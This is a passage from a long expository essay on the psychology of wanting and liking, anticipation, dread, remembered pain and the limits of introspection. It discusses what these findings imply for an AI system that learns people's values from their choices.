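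Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, doubts that these faces measure liking. Animals still make them when only the brainstem is left to control behaviour, so they may be reflexes with little connection to how rewarding the food is. The hotspots weaken this objection, since most of them lie well above the brainstem. Even so, a change in a rat's face doesn't establish that the rat feels anything. Researchers can ask people to rate how much they like something, but a rating can only capture what the person notices.

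### Removing dopamine and adding it

In the 1980s the dominant theory was that dopamine produces pleasure, and Berridge and Robinson believed it too. If the theory were right, a rat without dopamine should stop enjoying sugar. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments that used a toxin to destroy 98–99% of the dopamine in rats' striatum. The rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But when sugar solution ran into their mouths, they showed the usual signs of liking it.

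The rats' reactions to sweet tastes could still change. After being trained to dislike one sweet taste, they gaped and shook their heads at it. A drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine made them like a different sweet taste more.

Rats without dopamine also have trouble moving, which might be why they stopped eating in this experiment. The opposite manipulation helps address this weakness. When experimenters stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued and ate more food, but their liking reactions to it did not increase.

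Results in people agree. Suppressing dopamine lowers people's ratings of how much they want rewards, including drugs, but not their ratings of how much they like them. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, yet patients give normal liking ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes, even when they are apathetic about getting them. Some Parkinson's medicines stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of the patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which sometimes grow into compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating. Some patients crave their dopamine-raising medicine itself and go from one neurologist to another for extra prescriptions, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do.

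Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, concluded that dopamine gives rewards their incentive salience but is not responsible for pleasure or for learning about rewards. The claim about pleasure has held up well, but the one about learning is harder to accept now that researchers have created learned values in mice by stimulating dopamine neurons. Dopamine may well both drive learning through reward prediction errors and make cues more motivating.

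### Choosing a dose that feels like nothing

Wanting can also affect choices without the chooser's knowledge. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment by the drug researcher Marian Fischman in which cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an infusion. On one day, the choice was between a very low dose of cocaine and salt water. The dose had no detectable effect on the heart and produced no feeling of pleasure or arousal. The users said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more. "They tell me that they were not choosing cocaine over placebo," Fischman said. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a tiny dose of morphine that they believed was a placebo, but not for a real placebo.

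Pleasure from the infusion can't explain the users' choice, unless they felt something too faint to report. Robinson and Berridge see the choice as wanting without any conscious desire for the drug. But a model-free value attached to the button, built up by the drug's effect on dopamine, could produce the same presses. In either case, the users' choices contradict their sincere statements, and someone who only interviewed them would have missed the preference.

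Berridge cites a milder case from ordinary adults. Experimenters flashed happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly for people to notice, then offered them a fruit drink. Thirsty people who had been shown happy faces poured more, drank more and would pay more for the drink than those shown neutral ones, and angry faces had the opposite effect. Neither changed how people rated their own mood. The faces had no such effect on people who weren't thirsty, so how much people wanted the drink depended on the state of their body as well as on the cue.

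### A cue for disgusting salt

Experiments on salt show how strong this dependence can be. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes rats that learned what three tones meant. One tone came before a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea, which rats find disgusting. Another came before sugar, and the third came before nothing. Only the sugar tone made neurons in the ventral pallidum fire strongly.

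The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that depleted their sodium overnight. The rats had never lacked sodium before. The next test used the tones alone, so the rats had no chance to find out that salt would now taste good. The neurons fired at least as strongly for the salt tone as for the sugar tone, and their responses to the other two tones didn't increase.

Behaviour changes in the same way. Rats that had learned to associate a bitter or sour flavour with strong salt drank the flavoured liquid without the salt when they lacked sodium, although they normally avoid it. In another experiment, rats had learned to stay away from a metal lever that always came with an intensely salty squirt. When they first saw the lever after sodium depletion, they jumped on it and gnawed it.

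The rats gnawed the lever even though every experience they had had of that taste was bad, so these experiments separate wanting from learned value. They don't separate wanting from liking, because a lack of sodium increases both.

### Rescaling a learned value

Zhang and colleagues explain the change with a factor κ (kappa), which stands for the present state of the body. In the simplest case, where the reward comes right after the cue, the pull of the cue takes one of two forms:

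pull = κ × V

pull = V + log κ

V is the value the animal has learned for the cue, and the logarithm is natural. When κ is 1, the body is in the same state as during learning, and both forms give V. Hunger or a stimulant raises κ above 1, and having eaten enough lowers it towards 0. Each appetite has its own κ, so a lack of sodium increases the pull of salt cues without changing the pull of sugar cues.

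In the simulations, a cue for something good has a learned value of 1.3, a cue for something bad has −1.3, and κ ranges from 0.1 to 5. The table pairs some of these numbers with bodily states for illustration.

| Cue and state | V | κ | κ × V | V + log κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar cue, usual state | 1.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Sugar cue, after amphetamine | 1.3 | 4 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Salt cue, usual state | −1.3 | 1 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
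| Salt cue, body short of sodium | −1.3 | 5 | −6.5 | 0.3 |

Multiplying by a positive κ cannot turn a bad cue into a good one. A κ of 5 would make the salt cue five times as repulsive. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the additive form when a value changes sign and the multiplicative form when it only grows or shrinks. They considered a negative κ, but this would reverse the animal's ranking. If three strengths of salt water had values of −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 would give the strongest the highest value. Adding 4 to each gives 3, 2 and 1, so the mildest still has the highest value.

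A value learner that had watched one of these rats from birth until the injections would have seen it avoid the salt cue every time and inferred a value of about −1.3. Under the logistic choice rule, with β at 1 and staying away worth 0, a rat with that value approaches the cue 21% of the time. After sodium depletion, the additive form raises this to 58%, while the multiplicative form lowers it to under 1%. Watching the rat for longer before the injections wouldn't have helped the learner choose between the forms, because κ had always been 1, where the two forms agree. The learner would have needed information about the rat's body, such as that rats need sodium and that this one had run short.

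A longer version of the formula deals with cues further from the reward:

pull = κ × reward at this step + γ × learned value of the next step

Suppose one cue leads to a second cue, which leads to sugar worth 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The first cue has no reward of its own, so its pull is 0.9 × 10 = 9 whatever κ is. The second has a pull of 10, which rises to 20 if a drug raises κ to 2. Zhang and colleagues tested this with rats that had taken amphetamine repeatedly a month earlier, had just received a dose, or both. Neurons in the ventral pallidum normally responded most to the first cue, which carries the most information. In the drugged rats, the response shifted towards the second cue from its first presentation, while the response to the sugar didn't change.

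### Problems with the formula

Nobody measures κ independently in these experiments, and one must already know whether the value changed sign to choose between adding and multiplying. The formula is therefore better at describing the salt result than predicting it. *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models* (Smith and Read, 2018) proposes treating a stimulus as a bundle of attributes. Suppose strong salt water has a saltiness worth 0.5, which a lack of sodium multiplies by κ, and a harshness worth −1.8, which it doesn't change. The total is normally 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3. When κ is 5, it becomes 2.5 − 1.8 = 0.7, so multiplying the saltiness is enough to change the sign of the total.

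Planning could also explain the result, if the animal knew that the tone meant salt and could work out that salt would now be good. Zhang and colleagues concede this, but point out that the pull comes and goes with the cue. A rat presses the lever faster while the sound is on and slows down when the sound stops, although its body is in the same state throughout. If it were pressing faster because of a plan to get sugar, the faster pressing should continue after the sound stops.

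In some experiments, planning also seems slower to register such changes. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained rats to press a lever for sugar water and then gave them an aversion to the sugar water. Rats that had since tasted it again mostly stopped seeking it, while the others carried on as if they didn't know about their aversion. An online essay, *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, points out that this seems to contradict the result with the gnawed lever, where no new taste was necessary. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to separate systems, one in which the pull of a cue can change immediately and another in which a goal in a plan may keep its old value until the animal tries the thing again.

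The role of dopamine here is less clear than the stimulation experiments suggest. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) recorded dopamine neurons in six rats. Strong salt water normally lowered the neurons' activity below its resting level, but when the rats lacked sodium, it raised their activity more than sugar did. Yet blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where incentive salience is supposed to arise, did not change the rats' appetite for salt. Verharen and colleagues conclude that dopamine neurons detect this change in salt's appeal, but that the change must arise elsewhere. They measured how much salt water the rats drank, not how strongly a distant cue attracted them, so that attraction might still depend on dopamine.

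### Addiction as a test case

Robinson and Berridge first applied the distinction to addiction in 1993. Their incentive-sensitization theory starts from the finding that repeated, intermittent use of a drug can make a vulnerable person's dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and its cues. This sensitization can last for years after the person stops. If dopamine produces wanting but not liking, the pull of the cues will keep growing while the drug gives no more pleasure than before. In the formula, a drug with a learned value of 2 might come to have a pull of 8.

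The theory explains some things that the older account does not. In the older account, people take drugs for pleasure and then to escape withdrawal, but people relapse months after withdrawal has ended, and cocaine is addictive although its withdrawal symptoms are fairly mild. In a ten-year study of heavy drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking stayed high and stable. The theory also fits the way craving depends on cues. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, when they know they can't smoke, and start to crave a cigarette as landing approaches.

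The most extreme separation between wanting and liking was seen in rats. Experimenters stimulated the amygdala, a region that can drive the wanting system, whenever a rat encountered a rod that gave mild electric shocks. A normal rat avoids the rod after one or two shocks. The stimulated rats kept coming back to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it, though the shocks were still unpleasant. This shows that an animal can want something that only hurts it. The experiment required direct brain stimulation, but Robinson and Berridge suggest that people may also want a drug they don't like, at least in a few extreme cases of addiction.

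In their retrospective, Robinson and Berridge answer many critics and conclude that the theory has survived, though as its founders they are not neutral judges. Some researchers still see withdrawal and distress as the main causes of addiction. Robinson and Berridge accept that distress drives much drug use, but reply that relapse often happens without it, and that even happy events such as a promotion can reportedly trigger a relapse. Others describe addiction as a habit, but people with addictions have to find money, locate a dealer and negotiate a price, often in new circumstances each day, and they could not do that by following a fixed routine.

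One critic argued that the theory fails because addicted people often enjoy their drugs as much as ever. Robinson and Berridge answer that the theory only requires wanting to grow out of proportion to liking. They accept some of the blame for the confusion, because a figure in their original paper showed liking declining.

The evidence on dopamine in addicted people is more mixed. Some brain-imaging studies find a weaker dopamine response rather than a stronger one. Robinson and Berridge reply that laboratories suppress the sensitized response because they don't look like places to take drugs. Cocaine users did show the sensitized response when they could prepare the drug with their usual equipment. This reply is reasonable, but it could also be used to explain away any study that fails to find the effect.

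Researchers also disagree about whether addiction is compulsive at all, since people with addictions respond to prices and threats and often resist their urges. Robinson and Berridge think it can be, as hunger can be for someone who is starving. On their view, the urge distorts choice rather than overriding it. A person may resist many times in a row and relapse after failing once.

They don't claim this describes most drug users. By their figures, 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and many who misuse drugs in their twenties stop on their own in their thirties or forties.

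### Rolls on the normal case

Rolls thinks this research gives a misleading picture of motivation because it concentrates on exceptions. In his theory, the genes that make a sweet taste worth working for also make it pleasant, so evolution has to specify each reward only once. "Normally, we want because we like," he writes. When people eat one food until they are full, their rating of its pleasantness falls to about zero, and they stop eating it. If they are then unexpectedly offered a different food, they rate it as pleasant and eat more.

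He accepts that dopamine drugs and addiction can weaken the link between wanting and liking, but regards these as interference with a system that otherwise works. He also warns against mistaking a habit for wanting without liking, since an overtrained rat may press a lever without wanting anything.

Another of his examples shows that a mismatch on a single occasion is not enough to establish a real separation between wanting and liking. If there is a 50% chance of fruit juice worth 1, the motivation beforehand is 0.5 and the pleasure afterwards is either 1 or 0. The two differ every time, even though the system is working perfectly. To find a real separation, an observer has to compare their averages over many occasions.

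Rolls and Berridge agree that wanting and liking usually go together, but disagree about whether one representation of value produces both. The experiments seem to favour Berridge on this question, because habit can't explain why rats gnawed a lever they had only ever avoided, or climbed a barrier to reach a shock. But Rolls is right that the clearest separations between wanting and liking involve toxins, drugs, brain stimulation or disease. These cases establish that the two can occur separately, but provide little evidence of how often they do so in healthy people in everyday life.

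### From sugar to careers

The findings that apply most securely to people concern drugs, food and drink, where human and animal results agree. These rewards are unusual in that they arrive within seconds of a cue and give a pleasure that someone can rate immediately. A partnership at an accounting firm, by contrast, isn't consumed at a particular moment, and no facial reaction would reveal whether the accountant likes it.

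Incentive salience could still have played a part in her ten years. Seeing the name plates on the partners' doors may have triggered an urge to become a partner, which got stronger when she was stressed. But such urges fade soon after the cue is gone, and she also turned down an easier job and planned her life around the goal, which looks more like a considered desire. Her later boredom doesn't prove that wanting had separated from liking, since she may have expected to like being a partner.

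### Two errors for a value learner

A man might buy heroin every day, spend most of his money on it and find a new dealer whenever the old one disappears, yet say that he wants to stop. A value learner that uses the logistic choice rule would treat every purchase as further evidence that he values heroin highly, and the purchases would soon outweigh his one statement that he wants to stop. If it then maximised what it had inferred, it would get him more heroin, because it had mistaken a compulsion for a value.

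An obvious remedy is to infer people's values from what they like instead of what they want, and to discount any desire that brings no pleasure. This would have helped the rats at the shock rod. It would also help a Parkinson's patient who enjoys milkshakes but never goes to get one. A learner that only watched what he pursued would infer that he doesn't like them.

But if the accountant wanted the money for her parents' care, the remedy would discard one of her most important reasons because being a partner is dull. It would also discard the reasons of someone who keeps a promise to a friend who has died, or who saves money for grandchildren she will never meet. The learner can't tell the accountant from the heroin user by how hard each of them worked either, since both gave up a great deal. One difference is that the heroin user wants to be rid of his desire, while the accountant doesn't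 regret hers.

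## The pleasures of anticipation, experience and memory

The accountant may have enjoyed the partnership most in the years when she was looking forward to it. An event can please or hurt a person while they wait for it, while it happens, and when they look back on it. The economist William Stanley Jevons drew this distinction in the nineteenth century, and thought anticipation mattered most for economics because people spend so much effort providing for the future. *Temporal Profiles of Instant Utility During Anticipation, Event, and Recall* (Baucells and Bellezza, 2016) presents a modern version, in which the total utility of an event is the sum of what a person feels at every moment before, during and after it.

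Economists call the pleasure of waiting for something good "savouring" and the distress of waiting for something bad "dread". Together they make up anticipatory utility, while consumption utility is the pleasure or distress of the event itself. Savouring differs from the pull of a cue, which can draw someone towards a thing without feeling pleasant.

### A kiss in three days

Standard economic models assume that people want good things sooner and bad things later. The economist Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, asked 30 undergraduates how much they would pay for a kiss from a film star of their choice, and how much to avoid a non-lethal electric shock. He also asked about gaining and losing money. Each event would happen immediately or after a delay ranging from three hours to ten years.

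The answers about money fitted the standard models, but the others did not. On average, the students would pay more for a kiss in three days than for an immediate one. They would pay slightly more to avoid a shock in three days than an immediate shock, and a lot more to avoid one in a year or in ten years.

Loewenstein chose the kiss to rule out two other reasons for waiting. People sometimes delay a pleasure to prepare for it, but a kiss doesn't take three days of preparation. They also save things that will be scarce later, but a film star's kiss will be no scarcer in three days than it is today.

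His explanation is that people add anticipatory utility to consumption utility. For an event that is over in a moment, his model reduces to something like this:

pleasure of anticipation at a given moment = w × R × e^(−δ × time left)

R is the pleasure of the event, w is how vividly the person imagines it, and δ is how quickly anticipation fades with distance. The person adds up this pleasure over the whole wait, adds R, and discounts everything at a rate r according to how far off it is. If the wait lasts for a time T, the total is:

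value = w × R × (e^(−rT) − e^(−δT)) / (δ − r) + R × e^(−rT)

As an invented example, suppose a student has R = 10, w = 0.8, δ = 0.5 per day and r = 0.1 per day. Three days before the kiss, her pleasure from anticipating it is 1.8 per day, and this rises to 8 per day just before it happens.

| Wait | From anticipation | From the kiss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 day | 6.0 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
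| 3 days | 10.4 | 7.4 | 17.8 |
| 10 days | 7.2 | 3.7 | 10.9 |
| 30 days | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

She discounts all her pleasures by nearly 10% a day, but because she also enjoys anticipating the kiss, she does best to wait about three days for it. An observer who ignored anticipation would see that she values a later kiss more than an immediate one and wrongly infer that she prefers her pleasures late.

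For a shock with R = −10, every number in the table becomes negative. She would rather have the shock now than in three days, but she would put it off for a month if she could. Loewenstein thinks people treat the dentist like this. They put off going for as long as possible, but when a reminder card arrives, they ask for the first available appointment. To match the students' answers about a shock in ten years, this example would need slower discounting or stronger dread.

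The model also implies that people will mostly delay pleasures that are brief and easy to imagine, because anticipation makes a brief pleasure last longer. *Waiting for Merlot* (2020) suggests that people savour the wait for an experience, such as a comedy show, but are more impatient when waiting for a possession, such as a new gadget.

Thirty students' answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, but Loewenstein cites experiments with real shocks that had similar results. In one, rats tended to choose an immediate shock over a moderately delayed one. Rats waiting for a shock also have a faster heartbeat and higher blood pressure, so the wait itself seems to be bad for them.

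### Finding out early

People often want early news about things they cannot change. *The value of what's to come* (Iigaya, Hauser and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on this with 39 men in a brain scanner. In each round, the men saw the chance of a reward, from 5% to 95%, and how long they would have to wait, from 1 to 40 seconds. The reward was a picture of an attractive woman. If they chose "Find out now", they saw a symbol that showed whether the picture was coming. If they chose "Keep it secret", the symbol gave no information. Their choice changed neither the chance of the picture nor the wait, so someone who cared only about the picture would have no reason to prefer either option.

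On average, the men preferred to find out, and this preference was stronger when the wait was longer. The chance of the reward had no consistent effect across the group.

Loewenstein's model doesn't explain this result. Suppose that savouring a picture he is sure to see is worth 4 to a man over the whole wait, and that his chance of seeing it is 50%. If he finds out in advance whether he will see it, savouring is worth 4 half the time and 0 half the time, which averages 2. If he doesn't find out, he savours a 50% chance, which is also worth 2.

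Iigaya and colleagues therefore add another step, in which surprise boosts anticipation:

weight on anticipation = base weight + C × size of the surprise

C is how strongly surprise affects the person. Surprise is the size of a reward prediction error, calculated from expected anticipation as well as expected reward. Good news is surprising when the chance was only 50%, and in the model it boosts savouring for the rest of the wait. If the boost raises savouring by half, from 4 to 6, the man who finds out gets 6 half the time, for an average of 3, compared with 2 if he doesn't find out. If a longer wait doubles the savouring, the averages become 6 and 4, so the advantage of knowing rises from 1 to 2, as the men's choices suggest.

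Bad news is surprising too, and it boosts dread, so the model can also describe someone who minds bad news so much that they would rather not know.

The idea came partly from research on pigeons. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (Iigaya, Story et al., 2016) discusses an experiment in which pigeons could choose either certain food or a 50% chance of food with an early signal of the result. As the wait got longer, the pigeons shifted towards the 50% chance, although it gave them half as much food. After a signal that food was coming, some of them pecked enthusiastically until it arrived, while pigeons waiting for certain food were fairly quiet. The model also predicts that the pigeons should return to the certain food when the wait becomes very long, because discounting then outweighs anticipation, but nobody has clearly observed this in animals.

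The scans of the 39 men fit the model reasonably well. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead involved in judging how good things are, followed the model's anticipatory utility during the wait more closely than it followed the reward's ordinary expected value. The midbrain, which contains many dopamine neurons, responded to the prediction error when the symbol appeared. The hippocampus, important for memory and for imagining the future, responded to the size of the surprise and stayed more active after good news than after an uninformative symbol. It was also more strongly coupled with the prefrontal region in men whose choices implied more boosting, though the correlation was modest (0.37).

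These are correlations, and the experimenters couldn't control what the men thought about while they waited. In informal reports, though, the men mostly said that good news made the wait more exciting.

People may also be curious. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* (Brydevall, Bennett and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants could pay part of their possible winnings to learn the result of a 20-cent lottery early. They strongly preferred to find out early when doing so was free, and sometimes paid when it wasn't. Their brains' electrical responses reflected how much they learned as well as whether the news was good, which suggests that information might be rewarding in itself.

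Iigaya and colleagues reply that curiosity alone doesn't explain why the length of the wait matters, or why people in some experiments avoid early news about unpleasant outcomes. But Brydevall and colleagues cite other experiments in which people wanted early news about unpleasant outcomes too. Both motives probably exist, and a value learner couldn't infer which one someone had just from their paying for early news.

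### Why dread may matter more than savouring

So far, the model treats dread as savouring with a minus sign. Dawson and Johnson (2026), in *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences*, argue that dread is much stronger. They start from the same two parts:

U = U_C + U_A

U_C is the expected consumption utility, and U_A is the anticipatory utility that the person expects to accumulate before the result. For example, a coin toss might win or lose $100, with the result in three weeks. If each week of anticipation adds 5% of the outcome's value, the 50% chance of winning produces 7.5 units of savouring and the 50% chance of losing produces 7.5 units of dread, which cancel out. But if dread is twice as strong as savouring, the dread rises to 15 and the bet is worth −7.5, even though winning and losing the money still matter equally. If the coin were tossed immediately, the bet would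 be worth 0.

This person would turn down the delayed bet and would want any bet they had already made to be settled quickly. Dawson and Johnson think this helps explain why people who avoid risk also tend to be impatient.

Dawson and Johnson tested the idea with 17 annual waves of a British survey covering 13,969 people. Each year, participants said whether they were better or worse off financially than a year earlier, and whether they expected to be better or worse off in a year's time. They also completed a questionnaire on psychological well-being, scored from 0 to 36. Dawson and Johnson compared each person's answers across years, and took the effect that expecting a change had on well-being as a measure of dread or savouring.

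| | Better off | Worse off | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected change over the next year | +0.09 | −0.58 | About 6 |
| Actual change over the past year | +0.52 | −1.06 | About 2 |

Losses hurt about twice as much as gains pleased, a familiar finding. The ratio for expected changes was about three times as large, so Dawson and Johnson conclude that dread is a stronger emotion than savouring, even after allowing for the greater pain of losses. One possible reason is that waiting for something good mixes pleasure with impatience, while waiting for something bad is just unpleasant.

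The more people's dread exceeded their savouring, the less patient and less willing to take risks they were. The differences were small: a one standard deviation increase in this asymmetry went with a drop of 0.13 points in willingness to take risks, on a scale from 1 to 10, and about 1 point in patience, on a scale from 0 to 100. When Dawson and Johnson controlled for personality, the link with patience remained, but most of the link with risk lost statistical significance, mainly because of neuroticism, a tendency to have frequent negative emotions.

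Dawson and Johnson describe these results as "correlational, not causal", and their measure of dread can also pick up unhappiness that has other causes. Someone who expects to be poorer next year because her employer is failing may already be miserable at work. They controlled for many circumstances, including some in the following year, but a survey can't capture all of them. The ratio of six is therefore best read as a rough estimate for household finances, and it would be a mistake to apply it to kisses and holidays.

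A value learner should be careful about what it infers when someone refuses a bet. The person may be happy to take the risk but unwilling to spend three weeks thinking about it. If so, settling the bet immediately would help more than finding a safer one.

### Cold water and the end of an episode

Memory can also lead people to choose the more unpleasant of two experiences. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to keep one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students kept the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then for 30 more as the water slowly warmed to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant but less so for most of them. The extra 30 seconds only added discomfort, yet 22 of the 32 students chose the longer trial when asked which one to repeat.

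The choice depended on how the longer trial ended. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no improvement, 5 did. Most students said the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall. On average they knew it had lasted longer, but this hardly affected their choice, and one student said his choice didn't seem to make much sense.

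Psychologists now distinguish experienced utility, the pleasure or pain a person feels from moment to moment, from remembered utility, how good or bad the episode seems to them afterwards. Suppose, to simplify, that a student's discomfort is 8 throughout the first minute of each trial and then falls steadily to 6 during the long trial's extra 30 seconds. Adding up every second gives 480 units of discomfort for the short trial and 690 for the long one. But if he remembers each trial by averaging its worst and last moments, the short trial scores 8 and the long one scores 7.

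This is the peak-end rule. It also fitted an earlier study of patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but their length had no significant effect on how bad patients later said the experience had been. The worst and final moments predicted those judgements fairly well.

Later research has generally supported the importance of peaks and endings, but the rule is only an approximation. People also like experiences that improve over time, and they like to spread good things out. Kahneman and colleagues expected exceptions. They thought length might matter when an episode was much longer or shorter than expected, that the first moments would sometimes dominate, and that a bad ending could wipe out the pleasure of having hoped for a good one. Physical effort seems to produce a result similar to the cold-water one. Shadmehr (2013) describes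 an experiment in which people preferred pushing for longer with a force that faded gradually to pushing for a shorter time with an abrupt end.

Under the logistic choice rule, with β at 1, a 22-to-10 majority implies that the longer trial is better by about 0.8 units. A value learner that relied on this estimate might infer that students like an extra 30 seconds in cold water. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept a hand in the water, and they found no sign that the students were accepting extra pain for a better memory.

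But people sometimes make that trade knowingly. A climber may accept two days of cold and exhaustion because she expects to enjoy remembering the summit for decades. Her remembered utility is a judgement about how the climb went, but remembering it can also be a pleasure. Jevons counts that pleasure separately, as do Baucells and Bellezza. Correcting her memory with a second-by-second record of her discomfort might make the judgement more accurate while taking away some of the pleasure she climbed for.

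### Two people book a holiday

Nadia and Tom each book the same week in Lisbon, three months ahead. Nadia loves planning the trip, reading about the city and talking about it with friends, and the trip itself is pleasant enough. Tom hardly thinks about it until he gets on the plane, but he has a wonderful time there. The numbers below are invented and leave out memory. The cost is the enjoyment each of them could have had by spending the money on something else.

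| | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Looking forward to it | 60 | 10 |
| The trip | 30 | 80 |
| Cost | −50 | −50 |
| **Total if they book and go** | **40** | **40** |
| **Total for a surprise trip at the same cost** | **−20** | **30** |
| **Total if the airline cancels the night before, with a full refund** | **60** | **10** |

The booking has the same total value for both of them, so the logistic choice rule makes them equally likely to book. A value learner that observed only the booking might infer that they both love Lisbon. If it then spent their money on a surprise trip and told them on the morning of departure, Tom would be delighted, but Nadia would have been better off keeping the money.

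The cancellation has the opposite effect. Tom loses nearly everything he was paying for. Nadia has already had three months of pleasure, gets her money back, and by these numbers is better off than if she had gone. Her disappointment, which the table omits, would have to exceed 20 to change that.

A large amount of anticipation isn't enough to show that someone expects too much, though people do often misjudge how things will make them feel. Nadia's 60 units are spread over about 90 days, which is less than 1 unit a day, and she may know that the week in Lisbon itself will be worth 30.

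Other choices could help distinguish the two. Suppose a travel agent offers the same trip for 30 instead of 50 to anyone who waits until the last minute. Tom would get 80 − 30 = 50, which is better than the 40 he gets from booking early, while Nadia would get 30 − 30 = 0. But Tom might still book early just because he needs to arrange time off work. A learner could also ask them what they enjoy about holidays, which would probably be quicker here.

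### Is anticipation a value of its own?

A learner that only maximised the totals in the table would book holidays for Nadia and then have the airline cancel them the night before. This seems clearly wrong, and the reason depends partly on what anticipation is.

Dawson and Johnson suggest that anticipatory emotions might be feelings that predict how an outcome will feel. In Loewenstein's model, too, the pleasure of anticipation is proportional to the pleasure of the event, so someone who expects no pleasure from the event gets none from anticipating it. If Nadia learned that her trip to Lisbon would never happen, her pleasure in planning it would mostly disappear. On this view, her excitement is useful evidence about whether Lisbon is worth visiting, but a helper should aim for a good trip rather than for the excitement itself, which could be increased without making the trip any better.

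One argument for treating anticipation as a value of its own is that it feels good. Nadia's three months are pleasant whatever happens on the last night. If she died the week before the trip, it would be strange to say that she had got nothing out of it. The students who would pay more for a later kiss were apparently willing to pay for the wait, and Iigaya and colleagues found brain activity that tracked anticipatory utility separately from the expected reward. Savouring depends on a belief, but that does not matter much. Enjoying a football match also depends on believing that the players are trying to win, and fans still value the enjoyment.

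Dread is an especially clear example of how anticipation is more than a forecast. Someone who spends three weeks dreading a dental appointment that turns out to be painless predicted wrongly, but she still suffered during those weeks. A learner that counted only the appointment would assign no harm to the wait.

It seems most plausible that anticipation is both a pleasure or distress that matters to the person having it and a prediction that can be wrong. The plan to cancel Nadia's holidays fails because she wants to look forward to something that will really happen, and the totals in the table don't account for that. She would also stop looking forward to holidays once she noticed the pattern.

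This leaves a practical difficulty for a learner that knows more than the person it is helping. Telling the dental patient that the appointment won't hurt would make her forecast more accurate and her three weeks of waiting more pleasant. But if the learner knows that Nadia's hotel is next to a building site, telling her in the first week would spoil much of what she is paying for, while keeping quiet would leave her enjoying a false prediction. The learner can't tell from her booking which she would prefer.

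## How well people know what they want

A value learner can't tell from Nadia's booking whether she would want the bad news about her hotel, but it could ask her. Her answer will help only if she knows what she wants, and people can fail to know this in at least three ways. They can be wrong about why they chose something, they can be wrong about how an outcome will feel, or they may have no settled preference. In the last case they can still answer, but the answer doesn't report a preference they already had.

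Ruth is 37 and unsure whether she wants a child. She may not understand why she has put off the decision for four years. She may have a poor idea of how life as a parent would feel. Or there may be no fact yet about whether she wants a child. Researchers have studied these problems with different experiments, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Reasons for a choice

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In their best-known experiment, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason for their choice, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied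 that it had mattered.

In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half of them saw him behave warmly and half saw him behave coldly. His accent was essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the cold one found his accent irritating. They said disliking his accent had made them like him less, when his coldness had made them dislike his accent.

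People also credited causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, and left a description of a messy crib out of some copies. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect as the readers reported. Both groups were probably relying on a common-sense theory of what makes a scene moving, and reading the description didn't help students judge its real effect.

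Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, so these experiments can't establish how often people are wrong in everyday life. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, also argue that the shoppers may not have been wrong. Suppose a shopper looks at the stockings from left to right and prefers each pair to the previous one unless it is worse. If the pairs are identical, she will always choose the one on the right. Position determines the order in which she looks, but she chooses based on quality, as she says. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who sees apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly objects that shoppers in the stocking experiment were asked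 about the causes of a decision, while introspection is supposed to reveal the deciding itself.

These objections matter for value learning because a learner rarely needs people to know every cause of their choices. It can discover the effect of position by watching many shoppers. It needs each shopper to report only that she was looking for good stockings, and she may well have been right about that. The result with the novel is harder to explain away, because the readers estimated how much difference the description had made, and on average it had made none.

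### Swapped photographs

The stocking experiment shows that a group's explanations don't fit its choices, but it doesn't show which individuals were wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

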